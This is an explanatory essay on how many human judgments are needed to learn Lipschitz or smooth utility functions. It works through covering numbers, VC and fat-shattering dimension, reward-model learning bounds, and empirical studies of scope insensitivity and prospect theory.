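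*ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959) introduced the standard way to estimate the size of a set of Lipschitz functions. Suppose d quantities describe a town, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two towns is the largest difference in any one quantity. A resident's utility also lies between 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most L.

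1. Divide the space into cubes of side ε/L. This gives (L/ε)^d cells. Every state is within ε/(2L) of the centre of its cell, so its utility is within ε/2 of the utility at the centre.
2. Round the utility at each centre to the nearest multiple of ε. This adds an error of at most ε/2, so one rounded number per cell describes the whole utility function to within ε.
3. Walk through all the cells, always stepping to a neighbour. Neighbouring centres are ε/L apart, so their utilities differ by at most ε. The rounded value can therefore only go up one notch, stay the same or go down one notch.
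4. Multiply the choices. The first cell has 1/ε + 1 possible values and each later cell has at most three, so (1/ε + 1)·3^(M − 1) functions are enough, where M = (L/ε)^d is the number of cells.

Each cell after the first takes log₂3 bits (about 1.6), so the total grows in proportion to (L/ε)^d. *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) adapts the walk to connected regions of other shapes, where it may have to revisit some cells. If the states don't form a connected region, as with families of one child and families of two, no walk may reach them all. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) gives a cruder count that doesn't need a walk. It picks N reference states so that every state is close to one of them, and shows that (8/ε)^N functions are enough. At ε = 0.1, that is 6.3 bits per reference state.

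A cleverer code might need fewer bits than the walk, but with L = 1 and ε = 0.1 it still needs at least 5^d. There are 5^d points where every quantity is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the utility at each could be either 0.375 or 0.625. Every such pattern is compatible with L = 1, because the values differ by at most 0.25 and the points are at least 0.25 apart. Any two different patterns differ by 0.25 at some point, so no single function can be within 0.1 of both. The code must therefore distinguish all 2^(5^d) patterns.

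| Quantities | Cells | Bits that are enough | Bits that are unavoidable | Bits for a linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,587 | 125 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 16 billion | 9.8 million | 57 |

With three quantities, the bound is very useful. Scoring 1,000 unrelated towns to within 0.1 takes five levels per town, or 2,322 bits in all. With the bound, 1,587 bits are enough to score every possible town. With ten quantities, the walk needs 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. Even at the floor of 9.8 million bits, a resident answering one yes-or-no question per second, day and night, would need 113 days. Picking out one of the ten billion cells takes only 33 bits. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves more generally that describing a Lipschitz function on a space takes exponentially more bits than locating a point in the space.

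For the last column, we assume that utility is a weighted sum whose weights are at least 0 and add up to at most 1, so L is at most 1. With ten quantities, we can round each weight to the nearest 0.02. Each rounding error is at most 0.01, so together they change the utility by at most 0.1. Each weight then has 51 possible values, so 57 bits are enough to specify all ten.

As a case between these extremes, suppose the resident's utility is a sum of ten separate curves, one per quantity. Each curve can have any shape, provided its Lipschitz constant is at most 0.1 and its values stay between 0 and 0.1. Describing each curve to within 0.01 is the one-quantity problem on a smaller scale, so it takes 18 bits, and all ten take about 180. Nearly all of the 16 billion bits therefore describe interactions between the quantities. For example, the value of cleaner air might depend on the hospital, the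 rents, the schools and everything else at once. A Lipschitz bound allows all of these interactions as long as they don't make utility too steep.

### Dimension matters more than L

In the estimate (L/ε)^d, the Lipschitz constant L is in the base and the number of quantities d is in the exponent, so doubling L doubles the number of cells for one quantity but multiplies it by 1,024 for ten. With ε = 0.1, L would have to be a billion for one quantity to produce as many cells as ten quantities produce with L = 1. The council can't reduce the number of cells for ten quantities by finding an L below 1 if the best town scores 1 and the worst scores 0, because no two towns are more than one unit apart.

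A Lipschitz bound is weak between distant states, and nearly all states are far from each other. If we scatter 1,000 towns at random over three quantities, a typical town's nearest neighbour is about 0.05 away. Over ten quantities, it is nearly 0.3 away, so a bound of L = 1 lets the two towns' values differ by almost a third of the scale.

Smoother values reduce the number of bits somewhat. With Hölder smoothness β, the number grows as ε^(−d/β). When β is at most 1, this follows from the same grid, because utility changes by about s^β across a cell of side s, and keeping that change below ε requires s to be about ε^(1/β). When β is 2, we can fit a sloping plane in each cell instead of a constant, so the error shrinks with the square of the side and the cells can be much larger. For ten quantities and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number of bits is 10^10 for a Lipschitz utility (β = 1),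 10^5 for β = 2, and 10^20 for a utility with β = ½, like the square root.

However, those constants depend on d and can be huge. The rate describes what happens when the number of quantities stays fixed and the error shrinks. If the error stays fixed and the number of quantities grows, smoothness helps much less. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Hinrichs, Novak, Ullrich and Woźniakowski that, for functions with a fixed number of bounded derivatives, the difficulty still grows faster than exponentially with d. The survey also notes that approximation at every point remains exponentially hard for a class of infinitely smooth functions.

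A smooth utility function can still take many bits to describe, partly because the quantities it depends on can interact. Suppose a town is described by ten quantities. Setting each to its minimum or maximum gives 1,024 extreme towns, and suppose each of these independently has a utility of 0.375 or 0.625. A polynomial that is linear in each quantity separately can match all these values. It is infinitely smooth, and changing any one quantity never moves it by more than 0.25. But describing it to within 0.1 takes at least 1,024 bits, or more than a billion with 30 quantities.

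More promisingly, the states people judge may vary in fewer ways than their descriptions do. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances* (2021) shows that if the states lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, the exponent depends on d rather than D. If a town's wealth, density and industry largely determine its soot, waiting times, rents and seven other quantities, then the towns described by those ten measurements form a roughly three-dimensional family. The council could learn the resident's values for that family with about as much data as it would need for three quantities. But it would learn little about a plan that broke the usual pattern, such as one for a rich town with terrible air, because that town would lie off the surface.

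### What a jump costs

Suppose the resident's value is 1 up to some waiting time and 0 beyond it, and the council doesn't know the cut-off. A single number describes her utility completely, which isn't true of Lipschitz utilities in general, but the covering number of her possible utilities is infinite. If one candidate cut-off is 4 hours and another is 4 hours and 1 minute, the two utilities differ by 1 for every wait in between, so no function can be within 0.1 of both. The same holds for any two cut-offs, however close, so each one needs a separate function.

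This happens because we have been measuring error at the worst point. If we instead average the error over waits from 0 to 12 hours, all equally likely, those two utilities differ on only one wait in 720, so their average difference is about 0.001. If we rescale the waits to run from 0 to 1, the five utilities with cut-offs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough for an average error of 0.1. In general, an average error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε functions.

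The cut-off is also quick to find. The council can ask whether a six-hour wait is acceptable, then ask about three or nine hours depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten reliable answers are enough to find the cut-off to the minute, because 2^10 is more than the 720 minutes in the 12-hour range. More generally, finding a cut-off to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) questions.

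Learning theorists measure the difficulty of such yes-or-no classifications by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of states that the candidates can label in every possible way. For a single cut-off it is 1, because some candidates accept a three-hour wait and others reject it, but none rejects three hours and accepts five. If there are up to k cut-offs and approval switches at each one, the VC dimension is k. A class with a small VC dimension can be learned from a modest number of examples even if its functions have jumps.

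There can even be many jumps, as long as the resident never prefers a longer wait. Suppose we divide the waits into ten equal intervals and, in each one, round the midpoint between her highest and lowest utility to the nearest tenth. Her utility drops by at most 1 in total, so the midpoints are off by at most 0.05 on average, and rounding adds at most another 0.05. The ten rounded values never rise, and there are 184,756 such sequences, or 17.5 bits. The walk for Lipschitz utilities of one quantity gave 17.7 bits, but it guaranteed an error of at most 0.1 at every point, not just on average. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) deals with functions that can rise, fall and jump, but whose total movement is limited. Any such function of one quantity is the difference of two functions that never fall, so the number of bits is still of the order of 1/ε.

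A utility with a single cut-off is Lipschitz except near the cut-off. If we ignore the fraction t of all waits that are closest to the cut-off, the utility satisfies a Lipschitz bound of 1/t on the rest. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) uses a similar argument to bound covering numbers for functions that are steep at only a small fraction of states. Its bound is weaker than the one for Lipschitz functions, with roughly the cube of 1/ε replacing 1/ε inside the power.

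Averaging the error over states also makes high dimension less of a problem for ordinary Lipschitz functions. When the states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates such functions to within ε by polynomials of degree about 1/ε, however many quantities there are. A polynomial of degree 10 in 100 quantities has about 5 × 10^13 coefficients, which is far too many to learn from a survey but far fewer than the 10^100 cells in a grid with ten divisions per quantity.

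With more than one quantity, a jump happens along a boundary, and the information needed to describe the jump depends on how complicated the boundary is. If the resident rejects every town whose weighted total of ten defects exceeds some limit, the boundary is flat and the VC dimension is at most 11. The boundary might instead bend, with the longest wait she accepts depending on the soot and the rent. If that longest wait is a Lipschitz function of those two quantities with L = 1, describing it to within 0.1 is a covering problem with two quantities and 100 cells, and takes about 160 bits. That is about a tenth of the 1,587 bits for a Lipschitz utility of three quantities, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the space. But if any set of towns could be the acceptable one, the VC dimension is infinite, and the council can't infer anything about the other towns from her answers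 about some of them.

A few simple jumps therefore rule out worst-case guarantees but don't prevent learning. After its ten questions the council knows the cut-off to within a minute, but inside that minute its estimate of her utility can still be wrong by the full height of the jump. This would hardly matter if the town's future waits were spread evenly over 12 hours. But a council trying to save money will aim for the longest wait she accepts, where its estimate is least reliable. Here it can protect itself by aiming for a wait one minute shorter. With ten quantities and a curved boundary, it would first have to know which direction leads away from the boundary.

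## How many human judgments would then be enough?

The council found the resident's cut-off in ten questions because it could choose each question based on her last answer and she never made a mistake. Most learners have neither advantage, and most people's values are more complicated than a single step. The sample complexity is the number of judgments a learner needs to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen confidence. For some sets of possible values it is infinite, so we need to know whether more answers will eventually lead a learner to the truth before we ask how fast.

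### When more answers lead to the truth

More answers need not lead Alice to Bob's true preference, because he has rivals who disagree with him only about very foul air. Chambers and colleagues give the k-th rival a utility that falls linearly from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 1/k, then rises linearly to 1 at a score of 1. Suppose Alice keeps asking questions, but never about a score of exactly 0, and at each stage picks a rival that fits the answers so far. As k grows, the rivals' preferences converge, but not to Bob's. Each rival's utility takes every value from 0 to 1 in the shrinking interval between 0 and 1/k, so in the limit the foulest air ties with every other level. The limit is also incoherent, because it ranks a score of 0.9 above a score of 0.2 although both tie with 0.

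A cap on steepness eliminates these rivals only if we also fix the utility scale. If we divide the k-th rival's utility by k, the ranking stays the same and the steepest slope falls from k to 1. The rescaled utilities converge to a constant, which represents total indifference and so fits any choices.

This is why Chambers and colleagues need both a lower bound, a, and an upper bound, b, on how much an extra unit of consumption adds to utility. If we also set the utility of consuming nothing to 0, which affects no choices, the set of allowed utilities is compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges, on any bounded range of consumption, to a utility in the set. The upper bound b ensures convergence by preventing ever steeper dips. The lower bound a ensures that the limit still rises by at least a per unit, so it can't be indifference.

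More generally, they require a set of preferences that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and in which every preference is locally strict. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are states x′ and y′ arbitrarily close to x and y such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This excludes whole regions of ties. The experiment has to use options that eventually come arbitrarily close to every state, and Alice has to eventually ask about every pair of those options. Under these conditions, she can pick any preference in the set that fits the answers so far at each stage, and Chambers and colleagues prove that her picks converge to a single preference, which is Bob's if his is in the set.

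A second theorem allows Bob to make mistakes, as long as he picks the better option more than half the time. Alice now draws pairs at random and chooses the preference in the set that disagrees with the fewest of his answers. As the answers accumulate, the probability that her choice is more than any given distance from Bob's preference approaches zero. She doesn't need to know how often he errs or on which pairs.

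For an actual number of answers, Chambers and colleagues need a further condition, that the set of preferences has a finite VC dimension. Then the number that brings Alice within a distance η of Bob's preference, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

N(η, δ) = O(r(η)⁻² ln(1/δ)).

Here r(η) is the share of Bob's answers that agree with his own preference, minus the share that agree with the best-fitting wrong preference, meaning one at least η away from his. Suppose Bob picks the better town 75% of the time, and the best-fitting wrong preference reverses his ranking on 4% of pairs. It will agree with 73% of his answers, so r is 0.02. The sampling error in a percentage based on n answers is roughly 1/√n, so Alice needs about 1/0.02², or 2,500, answers to detect the difference. If the wrong preference reverses only 2% of pairs, she needs about 10,000. Raising her confidence from 95% to 99.9%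 multiplies the number of answers by only 2.3.

Unfortunately, Lipschitz utilities of two or more quantities have an infinite VC dimension. Suppose a resident's utility is the sum of an air score and a hospital score, so she is indifferent between all towns where the two add up to 1. We can place as many pairs of towns as we like along that line and add a slight ripple to her utility that raises one town in each pair above the other. For any pattern of answers, there is a ripple that produces it, and if the ripple is shallow enough, the slopes stay between a and b. So Alice will learn such preferences in the long run, but this theorem doesn't bound how many judgments she will need.

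In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues combine the two conditions. If the utilities share a Lipschitz constant and the preferences have a finite VC dimension, then after n answers the largest error at any state is at most proportional to n^(−1/(2d)) for d quantities. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many answers for two quantities and about a million times as many for ten. As with the thin spikes, the shared constant forces any disagreement to extend to neighbouring states, but random questions hit those states less often when there are more quantities.

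Guarantees of this kind can greatly overstate how many answers are needed. For gambles over three prizes, the earlier paper's bound grows as η⁻¹⁶ even when Bob's accuracy stays a fixed margin above one half, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 65,536. But once we fix the scale, a single angle completely describes a preference over these gambles. Two preferences whose angles differ by η disagree on a share of random pairs roughly proportional to η. So r(η) is also roughly proportional to η, and four times as many answers should be enough to halve the error.

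### Ignoring differences too small to matter

The VC dimension of Lipschitz utilities is infinite only because it counts variations of every size. The fat-shattering dimension ignores the small ones. It is the largest number of states at which functions in the set can be at least γ above or at least γ below a chosen level, in every combination. For Lipschitz functions, any two of these states must be at least 2γ/L apart, because a function can't change by 2γ over a shorter distance. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, there is room for 6 such states with one quantity and about 60 million with ten. The number grows quickly as quantities are added, as covering numbers do, but it is finite.

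Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, applied this kind of measure to shopping. A learner sees a shopper's past purchases, with the prices and her budget, and has to predict her future purchases. Beigman and Vohra proved that no finite number of purchases is enough if her demand function, the rule that takes prices and income to purchases, could be any demand function. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, attribute this to an infinite fat-shattering dimension, and say that Beigman and Vohra made the dimension finite by limiting how far demand can jump.

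Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, build on this result. For ℓ goods and demand with Lipschitz constant L, they put the sufficient number of purchases at the order of

(1/ε²)·[(L/ε)^(ℓ+1)·ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)].

For a fixed number of goods, this is roughly a power of 1/ε, which computer scientists count as efficient. But the exponent rises with the number of goods. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes 32 times as many purchases with two goods and 8,192 times as many with ten.

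With that much data, every Lipschitz demand function that fits the purchases is probably within ε of the shopper's own, on average over the prices she might face. Gauthier and colleagues use this to calculate how many purchases economists need to test a theory of choice. If the shopper's behaviour is further than ε from anything the theory allows, a sample of this size will contradict the theory with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculation requires knowing L. They cite a 2020 result by Kubler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis that doesn't require L when prices are uniformly distributed, but it doesn't show how to compute the constants.

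The Lipschitz condition in these results applies to what people buy, and a smooth utility function doesn't guarantee it. For example, a shopper who values tea and coffee by a fixed weighted sum has a smooth utility. If coffee gives her slightly more value per dollar, she buys it first, but a tiny change in price can make tea the better value and shift most of her spending. So a jump in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean there is a jump in values.

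### What the bounds imply for reward models

The same questions arise when engineers train a reward model on human comparisons. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study a network trained on N comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a judge's choice. They measure its quality by regret, the true reward lost on an average prompt when a system picks the response that the network scores highest instead of the best one. They assume that the true reward has Hölder smoothness β in d quantities, that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model or something similar, and that no response goes almost uncompared. The main term in their bound on regret is then of the order of

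N^(−β/[(d+2β)(3−2α)]).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear-cut people's preferences are. Call a prompt a close call if the best response beats an alternative with a probability of at most ½ + t. Luo and colleagues assume that the share of prompts that are close calls is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). At α = 0, this allows any number of close calls. At α = 0.5, halving t halves the maximum share, and at α = 0.9 it divides the maximum share by 512. Clear preferences help because an error in the scores matters only if it changes which response ranks first.

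For a Lipschitz reward (β = 1) with α = 0, the exponent is −1/12 for two quantities and −1/36 for ten. Halving the term therefore takes 2¹² (4,096) times as many comparisons for two quantities and 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) times as many for ten. As α approaches 1, the exponent for ten quantities approaches −1/12, and the factor for ten falls toward 4,096.

Much of the 69 billion comes from the method of proof. Luo and colleagues first show that the network's mean squared error falls as N^(−β/(d+2β)), and then bound regret by that error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), which is a cube root when α = 0. A tighter bound is possible because a system picks a worse response only if the network scores it at least as high as the best one. The reward it loses therefore can't exceed the sum of the network's errors on those two responses. This means average regret is at most a constant times the square root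 of the mean squared error, which is smaller than the cube root when the error is small. The factor for ten quantities then falls from 69 billion to 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

No proof could get the factor below 4,096 for ten quantities without assuming more than a Lipschitz bound. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, one better than the other by about ε, and that which one is better can change from each cell of a grid to the next. A Lipschitz bound allows this if the cells are about ε/L wide, so with d quantities there can be about (L/ε)^d cells, and a learner can't use comparisons in one cell to tell which response is better in another. Within each cell, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² noisy comparisons. Halving ε therefore multiplies the total by 2^(d+2), which is 4,096 when d = 10. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, each cell takes roughly a thousand comparisons under the Bradley–Terry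 model, so the total is about 100,000 for two quantities and ten trillion for ten.

Sun and colleagues prove a different rate for a network that scores embeddings. Its expected error in predicting people's choices is at most of the order of n^(−(1+α)β/[(1+α)β+d]), up to logarithms, where d is the length of the embedding. Here α is part of a regularity condition on the choice probabilities and is unrelated to Luo and colleagues' α. With α = 0, β = 1 and ten quantities (d = 10), halving the bound takes 2,048 times as many comparisons. Predicting choices is easier than measuring rewards, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 69 billion. The error in reward differences is of the order of the square root of the prediction error, so halving its bound takes about 4 million (2,048²) times as many comparisons.

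| Bound, for a Lipschitz reward | Data needed to halve it, d = 2 | Data needed to halve it, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, regret, α = 0 | 4,096 times | 69 billion times |
| The same, using the square root | 256 times | 17 million times |
| Luo and colleagues, regret, α near 1 | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| Sun and colleagues, predicted choices, α = 0 | 8 times | 2,048 times |
| Sun and colleagues, reward differences, α = 0 | 64 times | 4.2 million times |
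| Unavoidable regret if close calls are common | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Language-model embeddings usually contain far more than ten numbers. With 1,000 numbers, halving the first of Sun and colleagues' bounds would take 2^1,001 times as much data, a factor with 302 digits. Their theorem shows the method converges on the right answer as the amount of data grows, but it can't explain why reward models work with the amounts developers have.

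The two papers also give different advice about which comparisons to collect, because their goals differ. Luo and colleagues recommend clear-cut ones, and in their simulations regret rose as they replaced more of the judges' choice probabilities with random values between 40% and 60%. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because the error in an estimated reward difference is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. The error is therefore about 25 times larger when p is 99% than when it is 50%. If a resident chooses one town over another every time, the council knows which town to build but has little idea how much more she likes it. To estimate a Lipschitz constant, the council needs to know how strong her preference is, so it would also have to ask about towns she finds hard to choose between.

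### How extra structure reduces the number

All these numbers describe the worst function that the assumptions allow, and people's values may be much simpler. If the ten measurements of real towns form a roughly three-dimensional family, a method that exploits this needs about 2⁵, or 32, times as much data to halve the error, instead of 4,096 times. The reward in Luo and colleagues' main simulations is also simpler than the worst case. It has ten inputs but depends only on one weighted sum of their sines. They trained networks of many sizes on 16,384 comparisons, and a broad range of widths and depths came close to the lowest regret achieved. This supports their claim that the choice of network isn't critical, but it doesn't test how well networks learn an arbitrary Lipschitz reward in ten dimensions.

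Assuming a smoother reward improves the rate but increases a constant factor in the error bound. With β = 10, d = 10 and α = 0, halving the term in Luo and colleagues' regret bound takes only 512 times as much data. But their bound on the squared error contains the factor (⌊β⌋ + 1)⁴·d^(⌊β⌋+1), where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. This factor rises from 1,600 at β = 1 to about 10¹⁵ at β = 10, so a learner would need an enormous amount of data before the bound became informative.

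The problem becomes manageable under the much stronger assumption that values are linear. Zadimoghaddam and Roth consider a shopper who assigns each of n goods a fixed value per unit. If she buys more of good i than of good j, then i gives her at least as much value per dollar, so the ratio of their values is at least the ratio of their prices. Each purchase can tighten such limits for many pairs of goods. After on the order of n²·ln(n²/δ)/δ purchases, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner who respects all the limits will choose as well as the shopper would on at least a fraction 1 − δ of future occasions. With δ = 0.05, that expression is about 15,000 for ten goods and 72,000 for twenty. Doubling the number of goods multiplies it by less than five, whereas doubling the number of quantities squares the number of cells in a Lipschitz grid. Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to sums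 of separate curves, one per good, as long as each curve shows diminishing returns and has a bounded second derivative.

AI developers also limit how far training can change a system. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) analyse a common form of training in which a language model is rewarded for preferred responses but penalised for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. They prove that, for a finite list of candidate preference models and suitable data, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalised result grows only as 1/ε, so halving the error only doubles the comparisons needed. The penalty makes this possible because the model that achieves the best penalised result is at most e^η times as likely as the reference model to give any particular response, where η is larger when the penalty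 is weaker. Comparisons of the reference model's responses therefore cover everything the trained model is likely to produce.

A response can become at most 2.7 times as likely at η = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely at η = 10. The same factor, e^η, appears in the bound for learning during training, which also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. If the candidates have to cover all Lipschitz functions of ten quantities, this logarithm is enormous, so high dimension is a problem here too.

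### From judged states to all the others

So far the guarantees have mostly concerned average error on states like those in the data. A Lipschitz bound also gives a guarantee for each individual state. Suppose the true utility u and the learned utility v both have Lipschitz constant L and differ by at most ε at every state that people have judged. If x is within a distance r of a judged state z, then

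|u(x) − v(x)| ≤ |u(x) − u(z)| + |u(z) − v(z)| + |v(z) − v(x)| ≤ Lr + ε + Lr = ε + 2Lr.

Without further assumptions, this is the best possible limit, because u could rise at the maximum rate between z and x while v falls at that rate. A learner who knows L can do better by taking the midpoint of the highest and lowest values that the judgments allow at x, which is off by at most ε + Lr.

The bound requires both functions to be Lipschitz. If the learned utility has a larger constant M, the limit becomes ε + (L + M)r, so the guarantee can fail when the network's output changes sharply, even if how much humans care changes gradually. Engineers can at least examine or restrict the network, which they can't do with the person.

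The bound is useful everywhere only if every state is close to a judged one. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any quantity, L = 1, and the judgments are exact. A learner who guesses the midpoint of the range the bound allows needs a judged state within 0.1 of every state to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. This takes 5 judged states for one quantity, 125 for three and about 9.8 million for ten.

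Outside the region that people have judged, the error bound grows linearly with distance from the nearest judged point. Suppose the resident has given scores out of 100 to towns with 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 micrograms of soot, with the wait unchanged, and that L is 3 points per microgram and ε is 2 points. Between 10 and 20 micrograms, every level is within 1 microgram of a judged one, so the learned utility is off by at most 8 points. At 5 micrograms it could be off by up to 32 points, and at 0 by up to 62.

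Strong optimization tends to lead to towns far from the judged ones. A planner who searches thousands of possible towns for the highest learned score is partly searching for towns that the learned utility overrates. Near the judged towns, it can overrate a town by at most a few points, but far away it can overrate one by enough that it outscores every town that is really good.

There is a related, long-running debate about whether human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. If the goals omitted our desire for variety, for example, people might end up repeating one pleasant experience forever. The researcher Katja Grace doubts that any small error in describing what is good loses everything, and thinks much depends on whether people can keep correcting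 AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. Two descriptions of value that seem nearly identical to a person may be far apart in a network's representation, and leaving out one consideration can change the value of some states enormously. A Lipschitz bound on human caring doesn't settle the debate, which compares outcomes chosen under two different sets of values. The loss is small if the two utilities stay close at every state the optimizer can reach. Yudkowsky worries that they won't, while less worried people expect limited optimization and continued correction to keep the world in states where they do.

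As a precaution, the council could choose the state with the highest guaranteed value instead of the highest estimate. Under a Lipschitz bound alone, that state is always one the resident has judged, because the guaranteed value declines with distance from the judged states. If her best judged town has a learned score of 70 at 10 micrograms, its true value is at least 68. At 5 micrograms the guarantee is only 53, since her utility might fall by 3 points per microgram. To justify going further, the council has to know something about which changes are improvements. If it knows that removing each microgram of soot adds at least 1 point, like the lower bound a on the value of consumption, then air at 5 micrograms is worth at least 73, and the council can safely choose it without asking her.

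## How steeply do people's valuations change, and where do they jump?

The council's predictions relied on an upper limit on how fast its resident's utility could change, and its choice of cleaner air relied on a lower limit. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how fast people's valuations change in surveys, markets and races. Some valuations barely move when the quantity being valued changes a hundredfold, which is a problem for the lower limit, while the upper limit has trouble with valuations that shift abruptly over a single mile or cent.

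### 2,000 birds or 200,000

Waterfowl migrating through the central United States sometimes land in ponds of waste oil and die. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people in two shopping malls for the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Contingent valuation is the economists' term for a survey that asks people to price something nobody sells. Each person read one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

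| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

On average, people offered 10% more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Answers varied so much from person to person that the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about $21 to a rise of about $37. Even a $37 rise would be less than half of what people offered for the first 2,000 birds.

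This insensitivity to scope is compatible with a Lipschitz bound over the range in the survey. If saving no birds is worth nothing, the first 2,000 are worth 4 cents each on average, and the next 198,000 are worth 0.004 cents each. Nearly all the increase happens somewhere between 0 and 2,000 birds, and the survey didn't ask about any numbers in between. If people would also have paid $80 to save 20 birds, L would be at least $4 per bird. The answers do cast doubt on any useful lower limit on steepness, since a valuation that is almost flat beyond 2,000 birds gives a planner little reason to save the rest.

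Economists dispute whether the survey measured the value of birds at all. People may have named an amount that seemed suitable for a good cause, whatever its size. If so, dividing the payment by the number of birds would not show how much anyone values a bird. Or the questionnaire may have hidden the differences in the number of deaths. It described the deaths both as numbers and as shares of the 8.5 million birds on the route, which were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". All three shares are small, and someone who cared mainly about the survival of the population had a reason to treat them alike.

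A second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues suggests that the percentages weren't the whole explanation. They asked some people to value local centres that would limit the damage from oil spills of under 50,000 gallons, and others to value the same centres plus regional ones for larger spills. According to Desvousges, the results were similar to those for the birds.

Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, when it expected governments to use such surveys to calculate what it owed. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that they had chosen their questions without pressure or guidance from the company. But Desvousges recalled that Exxon had sent out a list of research ideas, and he thanked its staff for guidance on every aspect of the work. He also recalled expecting the bird survey to pass its test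 easily. The funding is a reason to examine the design closely, but it isn't enough to dismiss the three nearly identical averages.

The US government then convened a panel of experts, which published the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). According to Desvousges, the bird survey prompted the panel to require a scope test, in which separate groups value smaller and larger versions of the same good. Defenders of the method can point to dozens of later surveys in which people valued the larger version more. But a survey can pass with any statistically detectable increase. If payments rose from $80 to $120 for a hundred times as many birds, a large enough survey would pass, although each extra bird would add only 0.02 cents.

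In 2010, Boyle still thought it difficult to establish whether stated values respond to scope. He partly blamed designs in which each person sees only one version, because shoppers normally compare options side by side. He cites an experiment by Foster and Mourato in which people who chose among several levels of a good were more sensitive to scope than people in a parallel contingent valuation survey. This matters for the council because a resident who hears only about a town with 15 micrograms of soot may not know whether that is a lot, but she can compare it with a town at 30.

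People also tend to promise more than they pay. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which the median overstatement was 35%. If everyone overstated by 35%, L would be 35% too high, but the ratio between the value of 2,000 birds and the value of 200,000 would stay the same. So exaggeration alone can't explain the flatness.

### A kink, and a slope that becomes infinite

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a general shape for people's valuations in prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. They estimated the curve from the sure amounts that people considered as good as various gambles. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give the formula and the 1992 estimates:

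v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25·x^0.88 for a loss of x.

The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that losing an amount hurts more than twice as much as gaining it pleases. If the exponent were 1, each dollar gained would raise the value by 1 and each dollar lost would lower it by 2.25. The curve would have a kink at the reference point, but it would satisfy a Lipschitz bound with L = 2.25.

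The exponent of 0.88 changes this, because the slope for gains, 0.88·x^(−0.12), becomes infinite at zero, as the square root's slope does. The curve therefore has no Lipschitz bound. It is still Hölder smooth with β = 0.88, because |v(x) − v(y)| is never more than about 2.25·|x − y|^0.88. To show how steep the curve becomes in practice, the next table gives the average value per dollar of a gain, x^0.88 divided by x. For comparison, it also uses an exponent of 0.49, which Allen and colleagues report from a study by Gonzalez and Wu.

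| Size of gain | Value per dollar, exponent 0.88 | Value per dollar, exponent 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| $1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 cent | 1.7 | 10 |
| One ten-thousandth of a cent | 5.2 | 1,148 |

With an exponent of 0.88, the gain has to shrink by a factor of about 320 for the value per dollar to double. For the value per dollar to reach 10, the gain would have to be about half a millionth of a cent. If we consider only whole cents, the curve satisfies a Lipschitz bound with L = 1.7 for gains and 3.9 for losses. With an exponent of 0.49, the steepness becomes noticeable at amounts people handle.

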